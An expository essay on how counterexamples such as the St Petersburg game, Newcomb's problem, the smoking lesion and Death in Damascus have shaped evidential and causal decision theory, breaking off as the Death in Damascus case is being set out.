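# How counterexamples have shaped decision theory, from Newcomb's problem to logical uncertainty

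## What a decision theory is and what counts against one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the first formal version to the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of a game that ends early. Pascal proposed giving each gambler the expected money value of his position, which is the sum of the amounts he might win, each multiplied by its probability. This idea generalises to a rule for choosing between any two gambles, which is to take the one with the higher expected money value. Within sixty years, someone had found a gamble for which the rule seemed absurd.

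A counterexample in decision theory is a decision problem in which a theory's verdict, or its lack of one, strikes people as wrong. Many decision theories began as answers to such problems, above all to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, a predictor has filled a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of what the agent will do.

### Options, states and outcomes

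*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The rows are the agent's options. The columns are states, meaning whatever lies outside the agent's control and bears on the result, and each cell is an outcome. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, here 0.6 that it will rain. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome; in many examples dollars stand in for it. Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, ranks options by a weighted average:

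EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of each, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent takes option A. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, taking it comes to 5, so the agent should take it. (The subscript in P_A hides a large disagreement. "On the supposition that" can mean "given the news that" or "as a causal result of", and in Newcomb's problem the two readings part ways.)

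The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the 5s become 4, the 0 becomes 2 and the 10 becomes 8, the outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The theory therefore seems to require people to know their own wants more precisely than anyone does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this worry in 1944 with a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, those preferences maximise the expectation of a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. Leonard Savage (1954) derived the credences from preferences too. A critic can therefore challenge the theory by describing a case in which a sensible person breaks one of the axioms, without attacking the formula itself.

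A simpler principle, which needs no credences, rules out any option that is dominated by another. One option dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Neither option dominates in the table above, but if the walker didn't mind the weight, taking the umbrella would be worth 10 in any weather and would dominate leaving it.

Dominance reasoning is safe only when the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, discuss a table of Nozick's in which Act 1 pays 10 in one state and 4 in the other, while Act 2 pays 8 and 3. Act 1 dominates because it pays more in each state. But if the better-paying state has a probability of 10% when the agent performs Act 1 and 90% when the agent performs Act 2, then Act 1 averages 4.6 and Act 2 averages 7.5. Much of the dispute over Newcomb's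 problem is about what sort of dependence counts.

### Standard, description or design

People use the same formula for different purposes. Philosophers usually treat it as a standard of rational choice. Economists often use it to describe, or at least predict, what people do. People who build artificial agents can use it as a design for how those agents choose. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* mentions AI alignment as one motive for work on the subject.

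A case can refute one of these claims without refuting another. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who expect to receive $2,000 treat anything less as a loss, so their preferences over the same total sums change with how an experimenter frames them. This is evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, and Buchak reports that descriptive theorists have largely abandoned it. But someone who defends expected utility as a standard for how people ought to choose can reply that the people Kahneman and Tversky studied were making mistakes.

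A standard for judging decisions also differs from a design for making them. The reference article *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com presents expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures. On this view, rational people need only choose as if they maximised expected utility, and they don't have to calculate it when they buy bread. The length of the calculation is therefore no objection to the theory. It may be a fatal objection for an engineer, because a machine needs a procedure it can run.

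Buchak describes another use of decision theory, the interpretive one, in which a theorist infers a person's beliefs and desires from their choices by assuming that the person roughly maximises expected utility. Someone who gets up at seven to run, but occasionally sleeps through the alarm, still counts as preferring to run. An interpreter can tolerate an occasional violation, but under the normative standard every violation is a fault. Nearly all the counterexamples published since 1969 target the normative claim. They rest on a judgment about what a reasonable agent would do, so people who agree on all the numbers in a case can still disagree about whether it refutes a theory.

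### How a theory can fail

A decision theory fails most plainly when it gives a wrong verdict, which it can do by forbidding preferences that seem reasonable. In Maurice Allais's case (1953), it seems reasonable to prefer a sure $100 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $500 million, an 89% chance of $100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. It also seems reasonable to prefer a 10% chance of $500 million to an 11% chance of $100 million. But no assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. In Daniel Ellsberg's case (1961), an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow in unknown proportion. It seems reasonable to prefer a bet on red to a bet on white, and also to prefer a bet on white or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, but no single set of credences is consistent with both preferences.

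A theory may instead permit a choice that looks foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on a point by Brian Skyrms, gives the example of an offer made while a point-sized dart is flying towards a dartboard. Anyone who accepts loses $100 if the dart hits the exact centre, and otherwise nothing happens. The centre has probability 0, so accepting has an expected utility of 0, the same as refusing. Expected utility theory, as usually understood, therefore permits either choice, even though refusing dominates.

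Sometimes no verdict comes out at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised in 2004. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes an odd number of tosses n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility; if n is even, the player pays that amount. Weighting each payoff by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

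1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

which converges to about 0.69. But the same terms in another order converge to half of that, and by a theorem of Riemann's some order will produce any number one likes. Nothing in the game fixes the order. (Nover and Hájek imagine writing the payoffs on cards, dropping the cards and picking them up again.) The trouble also spreads. Raise every payoff by a dollar and the result is plainly a better game, but expected utility theory cannot rank it above the original, and any gamble with even a slight chance of leading to the Pasadena game has no expected utility either.

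A verdict can also be unstable. The agent works out that some option is best, treats its decision to take that option as evidence about the world, and then finds that another option is better. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it.

A sure loss requires a series of choices. In an example from John Broome that Buchak discusses, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering because mountains frighten him, would rather stay at home than visit Rome because Rome bores him, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home because staying would be cowardly. If Maurice starts with a ticket to Rome, he will pay a dollar to swap it for a week at home, another to swap that for the mountains, and a third to get the Roman ticket back. Philosophers call this a money pump. Most who use the argument take the pump as a sign that Maurice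 values the same thing differently under different descriptions, not as a warning that traders will exploit him.

Last, a theory may rely on a quantity that does not exist. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 theory became the standard form of evidential decision theory, interpreted P_A(o) as the ratio P(A and o)/P(A). Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that an agent who is still deliberating should not assign a probability to its own act. If they are right, P(A) is undefined, and so is every verdict of the theory. This counterexample is unusual because it does not depend on a particular story.

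### How defenders reply

One reply to a counterexample is to accept the theory's verdict and reject the intuition. Savage and Howard Raiffa both held that the preferences in the Allais and Ellsberg cases are irrational, however natural they feel.

A defender of the theory can also reject the case as unfair, impossible or misdescribed. Those who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem call it unfair when they answer that the predictor merely rewards irrationality. A defender may say that Maurice's case is misdescribed, because staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome for him from staying at home when he could have climbed a mountain. If the two are listed separately, his preferences no longer run in a circle. Several economists and philosophers treat the Allais case in the same way, by counting the disappointment of missing a near-certain fortune as part of the outcome.

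If a theorist may redescribe outcomes by splitting them as finely as he likes, nobody ever violates expected utility theory, so it can't serve as a standard of rationality. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. That seems right, but it means that the axioms alone no longer settle whether Maurice is irrational, because the answer also depends on whether it is reasonable to care about looking like a coward.

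The remaining replies concede something to the counterexample and either amend the theory or replace it. Skyrms proposed an amendment that reserves probability 0 for impossibilities, so the dart case is no longer a counterexample. Buchak's own theory adds a parameter for the agent's attitude to risk, and some settings of it permit the Allais preferences. Since one setting yields ordinary expected utility, whether this is an amendment or a replacement is partly a matter of taste.

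### The St Petersburg game

The oldest example illustrates most of these moves. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the puzzle, using a die, in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. In the version that Nicolaus's cousin Daniel made famous, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. By Pascal's rule, Paul's position is worth more than any sum of money, although he has a three in four chance of winning no more than two ducats. Nicolaus remarked that any reasonable man would gladly sell it for twenty.

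Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of Daniel's Latin paper of 1738, keeps the averaging and discards the money. A pauper whose lottery ticket gives him an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing does well to sell it for 9,000, he argued, and a rich man does well to buy it, so the two cannot be using the same measure of value. He supposed that a small gain brings a utility inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Adding up such gains gives a logarithm, and the game is then worth, to someone with a fortune of a ducats,

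(a + 1)^(1/2) × (a + 2)^(1/4) × (a + 4)^(1/8) × … − a

which comes to two ducats for a man who owns nothing, about three for a man who owns ten, and about six for a man who owns a thousand. Cramer had reached much the same idea ten years earlier. He got about 2.9 ducats by letting utility grow with the square root of money, and 13 by supposing that sums above 2²⁴ ducats make no further difference.

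The repair held for nearly two centuries, until the mathematician Karl Menger changed the game's prizes in 1934. *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters 2011) gives the new prize as W·exp(2ⁿ) − W, where W is the player's wealth. Ignoring the ticket price, a player who wins it ends up with W·exp(2ⁿ). With logarithmic utility, that is a gain of 2ⁿ units. The probability is still 1/2ⁿ, so the expected gain is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Only a bounded utility function avoids this problem, because if utility has no upper limit, then for every n some prize is worth at least 2ⁿ units, and a game that offers those prizes at the same probabilities has infinite expected utility.

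Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper a classic above all criticism, but Peters argues that mathematical errors invalidate its conclusion. Menger left the price of the ticket out of his equations, though on a logarithmic scale the loss from staking one's whole fortune is infinite. He also thought it obvious that no normal person would stake a fortune on the game, even though its smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth. Both objections to Menger's example are fair, but a small change rescues it. If the game pays nothing unless the first ten tosses all land tails, and keeps Menger's prizes after that, logarithmic utility implausibly implies that a player should give up any amount short of his entire fortune for a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning anything.

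Kenneth Arrow responded to the St. Petersburg game by holding that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern imply this too, though anyone who thinks goods could be valuable without limit will take that as a reason to doubt the axioms. Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, since no bank is indefinitely large. Hájek and Michael Smithson answered that even a small credence that the offer is genuine gives it infinite expected value, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Hájek and Nover have argued that no finite price for the game is too high, because the full game is worth at least as much as any version that stops after a fixed number of tosses, and the value of those versions grows without limit as the number of tosses increases.

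### What "complete" could mean

Calling a decision theory "complete" might mean that it yields a verdict in every problem, that all its verdicts are correct, or that nothing else bears on rational choice. A theorist can hold one of these without the others, so the history of counterexamples is not simply a series of theories believed complete until a case overturned them. Kenny Easwaran, for instance, answers the dart problem by denying that a tie in expected utility obliges the agent to be indifferent. In his view the theory is correct, but something else, such as dominance, has to break ties.

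The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes normative decision theory as a search for criteria that an agent's attitudes should satisfy "in any generic circumstances". A single far-fetched case can therefore count against a decision theory, even though it would not count against a rule of thumb.

Several decision theorists have acknowledged exceptions to their own theories, limited their scope or revised them. Bernoulli hoped to define value in a way that made the calculation "universally acceptable without reservation". Two paragraphs later he gave an exception to his hypothesis that the rich gain less from an extra ducat: a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will value that gain more than a poorer man who is free. He thought there were endless examples of this kind but considered such cases exceedingly rare. He also wrote that other obligations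 kept him from developing the principle into a complete theory. Savage's treatment of acts with infinitely many possible outcomes works only if utility is bounded, so it excludes the St Petersburg game. Jeffrey added a ratifiability condition to his own theory in 1983. In August 2009, Wei Dai posted an early version of updateless decision theory, which evaluates choices without first conditioning on what the agent has observed, to the forum LessWrong. He revised it six months later in a post whose title, according to Timelines Wiki, includes the words "Fixing a Bug".

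## Newcomb's problem and the split between evidence and causation

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, invented the problem. Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from Martin Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's, and published it in 1969.

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, trusts the forecast, and knows that nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box.

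| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates because it pays $1,000 more in each column. But one-boxers nearly always find $1 million in the opaque box, while two-boxers nearly always find it empty. *Preface to this edition* (2016), in the reissue of Ellery Eells's book on rational decision and causality, describes Nozick's problem as a conflict between the dominance principle and Jeffrey's theory, which most philosophers of the time knew. The reference article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is.

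In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must be likely to be right whichever option the agent takes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first met the problem, he saw nothing odd in a predictor that is right 90% of the time, because nearly everyone would take both boxes and it could forecast two-boxing every time. Such a predictor would be wrong about every one-boxer, so no one would ever get the million.

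### The two formulas

The previous section left open how to read the probability of an outcome "on the supposition that" the agent acts in a certain way. Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as an ordinary conditional probability. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ C(w|a) × u(w)

where w runs over the ways the world might be, C(w|a) is the agent's credence in w given that it does a, and u(w) is the utility of w. The best act is the one that would be the best news.

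Let p be the predictor's accuracy for either choice. Then

V(one box) = 1,000,000p
V(both boxes) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. So EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor does barely better than chance. At 99% accuracy, the figure Kment uses in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

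Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the weighted average and changes the weights. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, complained that decision theory in its best-known form leaves causal relations unmentioned, though he also thought it simple and elegant. His formula is

U(a) = Σ C(k) × V(a and k)

Here k runs over hypotheses about what depends causally on the choice and what does not. In Newcomb's problem there are only two that matter: the million is there whatever the agent does, or it is absent whatever the agent does. The agent weights each hypothesis by its credence C(k), not by C(k|a), so the news that the act would bring has no effect on the weights. If q is the agent's credence that the box is full,

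U(one box) = 1,000,000q
U(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every q, and the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to the gap.

Stalnaker (1980) proposed an early version of causal decision theory in a letter to Lewis. He conceded that if the agent had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that the agent was about to get a million. But that is no reason to regret taking two, since choosing differently could have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts. Two-boxers have another argument, which Kment traces to Nozick. If the agent could see into the opaque box, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. The agent already knows this, so it may as well do now what it would do with better information.

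(Causal decision theorists don't simply tell people to do whatever causes good things. Kment imagines that a department will improve the world if anyone presses a button today, and that Mary is certain to press hers shortly after 8 p.m. If you press yours before then, your act causes the improvement. But the world improves anyway, so you have no reason to press. What counts is whether the outcome depends on the act, and this is what the hypotheses k describe.)

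### Lesions, genes and tickles

Newcomb's predictor is a strange basis for a theory of choice, but opponents of EDT soon found medical cases with the same structure. In 1980 Brian Skyrms imagined that a lesion in the artery wall causes hardening of the arteries and also leads people to eat more cholesterol, while the cholesterol slows the damage. For someone who believes this, eating a high-cholesterol breakfast is evidence of damaged arteries, even though it can only help them. Skyrms thought a rational man would eat it.

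The better-known case concerns smoking. Suppose that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Half the population has the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer; of the rest, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Then 42% of smokers get cancer but only 18% of non-smokers do. If smoking is worth 10 to the agent and cancer −100, we get:

| | EDT | CDT |
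|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 42 = −32 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Abstain | −18 | −30 |

The 30 in the CDT column is the overall risk of cancer, which is the same for either act. On these numbers, EDT favours giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about one's genes. That seems wrong to many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Statisticians call this pattern confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models the case with one equation for each variable, in which the lesion helps determine both smoking and cancer. EDT compares the average utility of people who in fact smoke with that of people who don't. CDT compares two imaginary populations, one in which everybody smokes and one in which nobody does. To model an intervention, one replaces the equation for smoking with a fixed value, which leaves everyone's lesions unchanged.

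Ellery Eells defended EDT in 1982 by looking more closely at what the agent knows. The gene presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", and an agent can notice its own cravings. Suppose that all carriers, and only carriers, have the craving. An agent who feels it already knows that it has the gene, so its risk is 50% whether or not it smokes, and smoking is worth −40 against −50 for abstaining. An agent who doesn't feel it has a 10% risk either way, and smoking is again better by 10. Since smoking gives the agent no further evidence about the gene, EDT and CDT agree.

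Whether this defence succeeds depends on how the gene influences smoking. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that the tickle lies on the causal path between the gene and smoking, which is why knowing about the tickle can stand in for knowing about the gene. The defence therefore fails if the gene also affects smoking by a second path. For example, if the gene also makes people bad at carrying out a decision to abstain, then actually abstaining is still good news for someone who has felt the craving. The defence also fails for people who misread their own desires.

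A tickle will not turn evidentialists into two-boxers either. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the conditions a case must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. One is that nothing the agent knows, including a first inclination noticed while deliberating, should rationally alter the probability that the forecast is correct, given either choice. This condition rules out tickles by stipulation. Most evidentialists don't mind, since they think taking one box is right. The medical cases therefore count less against EDT than they first seem to. They refute it only for an agent whose choice is still evidence about the gene after the agent has considered everything it knows about itself.

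### A computer that is best left alone

Vassend offers a case against EDT with no predictor and no hidden common cause. Your computer works well except that it sometimes freezes. You know nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby. Clearly you should leave it alone, and the reasoning seems to need only two claims:

1. Leaving the computer alone will not affect the probability that it works.
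2. Tinkering with it will lower that probability.

In Vassend's formal model, a machine works if two of its parts are in matching states. Each part is about equally likely to be in either of two states, but the first drives the second, so they nearly always match. Forcing the second part into a fixed state breaks this connection and lowers the chance of a match to about a half. CDT accommodates both claims easily, because doing nothing leaves the machine's probabilities unchanged, while forcing the part changes them.

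EDT has trouble because an agent's overall credence that the computer will work must be a weighted average of its credences given each act. If one of those equals the average and all the others fall below it, the average is less than itself. This is a contradiction, and no extra conditioning on common causes removes it. (The proof does need the agent to give tinkering some probability. Someone already certain to leave the computer alone could hold both claims, but then there would be little left to deliberate about.)

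An evidentialist can reply by giving up the first claim. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of working if you leave it alone and 50% if you tinker, and you think there is a 20% chance that you will tinker. Then your credence that it will work is 82%, and deciding to leave it alone raises that to 90%. EDT now ranks the options correctly. Vassend objects that your expectation should come from how the computer has behaved, not from guesses about your own meddling, and that a theory should get the right verdict for the right reason. An evidentialist could also adopt the causal theorist's probabilities, but Vassend answers that there would then be no difference between the two theories. He makes a fair point about how people reason, but the computer case is a weaker counterexample than the smoking case, because EDT can still give the verdict that everyone wants.

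### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The oldest complaint against CDT is that its followers end up poor. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave the argument a careful form in 2012, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People who take one box get more money, on average, than people who take both.
2. Anyone can see this beforehand.
3. So it is foreseeable that one-boxing does better.
4. So anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem picks an option that foreseeably does worse.
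5. It is therefore rational to take one box.

Nobody disputes the first two premises, but causalists object to the third because the averages compare people who faced full boxes with people who faced empty ones. Among people whose boxes had the same contents, those who took both boxes did $1,000 better. The smoking case supports this objection, since non-smokers foreseeably get less cancer than smokers even though abstaining protects nobody. If averages of this kind settled the matter, they would also rule out smoking.

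Two-boxers who are asked why they aren't rich usually reply that the predictor decided in advance to reward irrationality, and that no theory of choice can guarantee riches in such a world. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis considers whether causalists can raise the same objection against EDT by imagining a predictor who enriches people for being irrational by EDT's standards. He finds that the story contradicts itself. Once the predictor has convincingly announced that it rewards a certain choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT favours it. Only causalists therefore face the objection, but Lewis still favoured taking both boxes.

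A fictional two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* argues that creating wealth, rather than possessing it, indicates rationality in the long run. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer adds $1,000 to what was already on the table, while the one-boxer adds nothing. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, agrees with Lewis that the argument from riches does not resolve the dispute. That seems right, because the step from the second premise to the third uses "does better" in the very sense under dispute.

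Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes to measure a theory by imagining that someone imposes it on a whole population, perhaps through education, and asking how well people then do on average. He also proposes "personal decision theory", on which agents maximise their own estimate of what would happen to them personally, and shows that it is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. In Newcomb's problem, the result of any such test depends on when the theory is imposed. People who learn to take one box before the predictor examines them will find $1 million in it, while those who learn to do so after it has filled the boxes will each lose the $1,000 they would have gained by taking both.

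### Predictors that could exist

Ahmed once called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and J. L. Mackie doubted in 1977 that any conceivable situation fits the whole description. Neal disagrees. EDT favours one box even if the predictor's accuracy is just over 50%, so the predictor needs only ordinary statistical patterns in facts such as people's age and the courses they have taken. People must also have plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thoughts might influence the prediction. Such an experiment would be expensive and perhaps unethical, but it needs no new technology. Neal argues that taking both boxes is plainly rational once we picture the experiment concretely.

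But Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the person's thoughts in detail. On a functionalist view of the mind, the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, so the simulated person is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If s is your credence that you are the simulation, one-boxing brings an expected gain of 1,000,000s to the real person and an expected loss of 1,000(1 − s). CDT therefore favours one-boxing when s is more than 1 in 1,001, provided that a simulated you would want the real one to be rich. Neal shows that choosing at random may be best if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

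This ingeniously explains why one-boxing appeals to people. It accounts for the intuition in the perfect case and implies that it doesn't carry over to ordinary forecasts. But not everyone will accept that a case with simulated choosers is still Newcomb's problem, and Neal acknowledges that one might think it breaks the conditions.

### The prisoner and his twin

The prisoner's dilemma has no predictor, so nobody can reply that somebody is rewarding irrationality. In a version that Lewis published in 1979, each of two prisoners may take $1,000 or leave it, and each also gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves his thousand. Neither can influence the other, and taking the thousand dominates leaving it. Each prisoner faces the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

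Suppose the other prisoner is an exact copy of the first, in an identical cell and with the same thoughts, so that both will make the same choice. EDT values leaving the money at $1,000,000 and taking it at $1,000, so two copies who follow EDT leave it and get $1,000,000 each. CDT values taking the money at $1,000 more than leaving it, whatever credence the agent has that its copy will leave the money, so two copies who follow CDT take it and get $1,000 each.

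Many people find this harder to accept than two-boxing. Neal's simulation argument doesn't help here, since both prisoners are real and neither one's choice affects the other's. Neal argues that ordinary prisoner's dilemmas resemble an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, and that not cooperating is correct under the usual assumptions, which exclude most people's actual motives. A causalist can defend the same choice for the twins by arguing that if I had left the money, my copy would still have done what he did. But the causalist must also agree that the two were never going to choose differently. Functional decision theory, which comes later in this history, recommends cooperating.

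### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

In Newcomb's problem, the agent might get $1,001,000 with luck. In cases that Ahmed published in 2013, the agent knows that the tempting outcome is impossible.

Suppose you are certain that determinism is true, so that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together settle everything you do. Let P be the proposition that they settle that you will not raise your arm. You can raise it or keep it down, and your choice commits you to one of two bets on P:

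| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If you raise your arm, P is false and you lose a dollar. If you keep it down, P is true and you win a dollar, so you should keep it down. But P is about the past and the laws of nature, which you can't influence. With credence c in P, CDT values raising your arm at 11c − 1 and keeping it down at 11c − 10. It therefore favors raising your arm by $9, even though that means betting on a proposition that is false if you make the bet.

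Ahmed's companion case concerns only the laws. You are confident that L, a deterministic theory, is true. You must assert or deny L, and you care only about speaking the truth. Asserting it looks right. On Lewis's standard account of what would have happened if someone had acted otherwise, the past would have been almost exactly the same, and a small violation of the actual laws would have allowed the different act. If you would speak truly by asserting L, then L and yesterday's state together lead to your asserting it. If you had denied L instead, yesterday would have been the same, so L would have failed and your denial would have been true. The denial would therefore be true whenever the assertion would be, so CDT can never rank the assertion higher.

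One could instead suppose that if one had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different. This corrects both verdicts, but Kment constructs another bet as a counterexample. The bet is on a proposition that specifies yesterday's actual state and lets the laws vary, and the theory again favours betting against what one is doing.

Adam Elga gave a proof of this difficulty in 2022, using two problems in which you are confident that a deterministic theory D is true. In the first, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false, so you should raise it. The second is a Newcomb problem about the same act. Let H be the proposition that the universe began in one of the states that, under D, lead to your raising your hand. You get a large sum m if H is true, and a small sum t for keeping your hand down,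 so a causalist keeps it down.

No credences justify both choices. Supposing that you raise your hand, let a be your credence that D and H are both true and b your credence that H is true but D is not. D cannot then be true without H. Supposing that you keep your hand down, let d be your credence that H is true but D is not, and f your credence that both are false. D and H cannot then both be true. The first choice requires

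a > d + f

and the second requires m(a + b) < md + t. Since this has to hold however small t is beside m, a + b can be no more than d. Putting these together gives d + f < d − b, so b + f is less than zero. But b and f are positive.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the proof's algebra but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof assumes that the agent evaluates both problems with the same credences. But when a deliberating agent notices which act it is leaning toward, it gains evidence about what it will do, and so about what a good predictor, or a true theory, has forecast. Two agents who start with the same credences but face different prizes will lean differently and end up with different credences.

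In her illustration, set in New Jersey, a reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if the forecast was that you would go there. You start out 75% confident that you will stay. Staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so you lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In a separate problem, another predictor has paid $20 into your bank account if the forecast was that you would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is now $5 better whatever the forecast, so you go. You have stayed in one problem and gone in the other from the same starting credences, without inconsistency. If both predictors make their offers at once, you face a third problem, in which going no longer dominates staying. At your starting credences, going is worth $23.75 and staying $22.50.

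The reply answers the proof, but it makes the advice depend on the agent's initial credences. In Skyrms's version of this process, someone who began 75% confident of going to Secaucus would go there and collect $15, while you stay in Hoboken for $10. Fusco would prefer a version that lets the agent accept a temporary fall in expected utility to reach the better result. Both versions require credences about one's own acts. As the previous section explained, Spohn and Levi hold that a deliberating agent should not have such credences.

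Kment takes the bets to show that CDT itself needs changing. Its mistake, he argues, is to evaluate an act by imagining that facts beyond the agent's influence were otherwise. An agent who is certain of such a fact should hold it fixed, and "I keep my arm down if and only if P is true" is a fact of this kind. His theory asks first whether the facts that the decision cannot affect, including the past and the laws, already settle whether the agent does a. Write F for the proposition that they do, and ◇a for the proposition that they are at least compatible with a. Then

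value of a = C(F|◇a) × V(a, given F) + C(not F|◇a) × U(a, given not F)

The agent uses EDT on the assumption that its act is already settled, uses CDT on the assumption that it is not, and averages the two. This gives the right answer about raising your arm. In Newcomb's problem, the verdict depends on the agent's view of determinism. Someone certain that the past and the laws of nature settle the choice should take one box, even if the predictor sometimes errs, while someone certain that they don't should take both. By the same reasoning, prisoners should leave the money if they are certain that facts they can't change guarantee they will make the same choice.

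Kment's theory also gives odd verdicts. Suppose you are 70% confident that L is true. You give 60% to the hypothesis that L is true and that L and yesterday's state lead you to deny it, and 10% to the hypothesis that L is true and they lead you to assert it. The remaining 30% goes to the hypothesis that L is false and the laws leave your choice open. To evaluate asserting L, Kment discards the first hypothesis, under which you can't assert it, and L's probability falls to 25%. To evaluate denying L, he discards the second, under which you can't deny it, and the probability that L is false rises to about 33%. Denying L is therefore more likely to be correct than asserting it, so on his theory you should deny L even though you think it is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but others may take it as a counterexample. He also says that the present version of his theory leaves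 several other known problems for CDT unsolved.

### Where philosophers stand

Neither theory has replaced the other. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21.3% one box, while nearly half gave another answer. In the 2020 survey, according to the article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% one. The surveys drew on different groups of philosophers, so the slightly smaller gap in 2020 means little. Most respondents to either survey do not specialise in decision theory, and the choice of one box or two does not always show which theory someone accepts. Neal, for example, accepts CDT but would take one box from a predictor that simulates him.

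## Cases in which choosing an option makes it look worse

In Newcomb's problem, CDT favours taking both boxes whatever the agent believes about the forecast. In other problems, the best act depends on what the predictor forecast. Settling on an act can then give the agent evidence about the forecast that makes a different act look better. Philosophers call this decision instability.

### Death in Damascus

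The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, who adapted an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. (Death was surprised because he already knew that their appointment was in Aleppo.)

Suppose the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he wrote weeks ago on the basis of highly reliable predictions, and tomorrow he will go to the city it lists. The man survives only if he is in the other city. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let q be the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Then

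U(stay in Damascus) = 100q
U(flee to Aleppo) = 100(1 − q)

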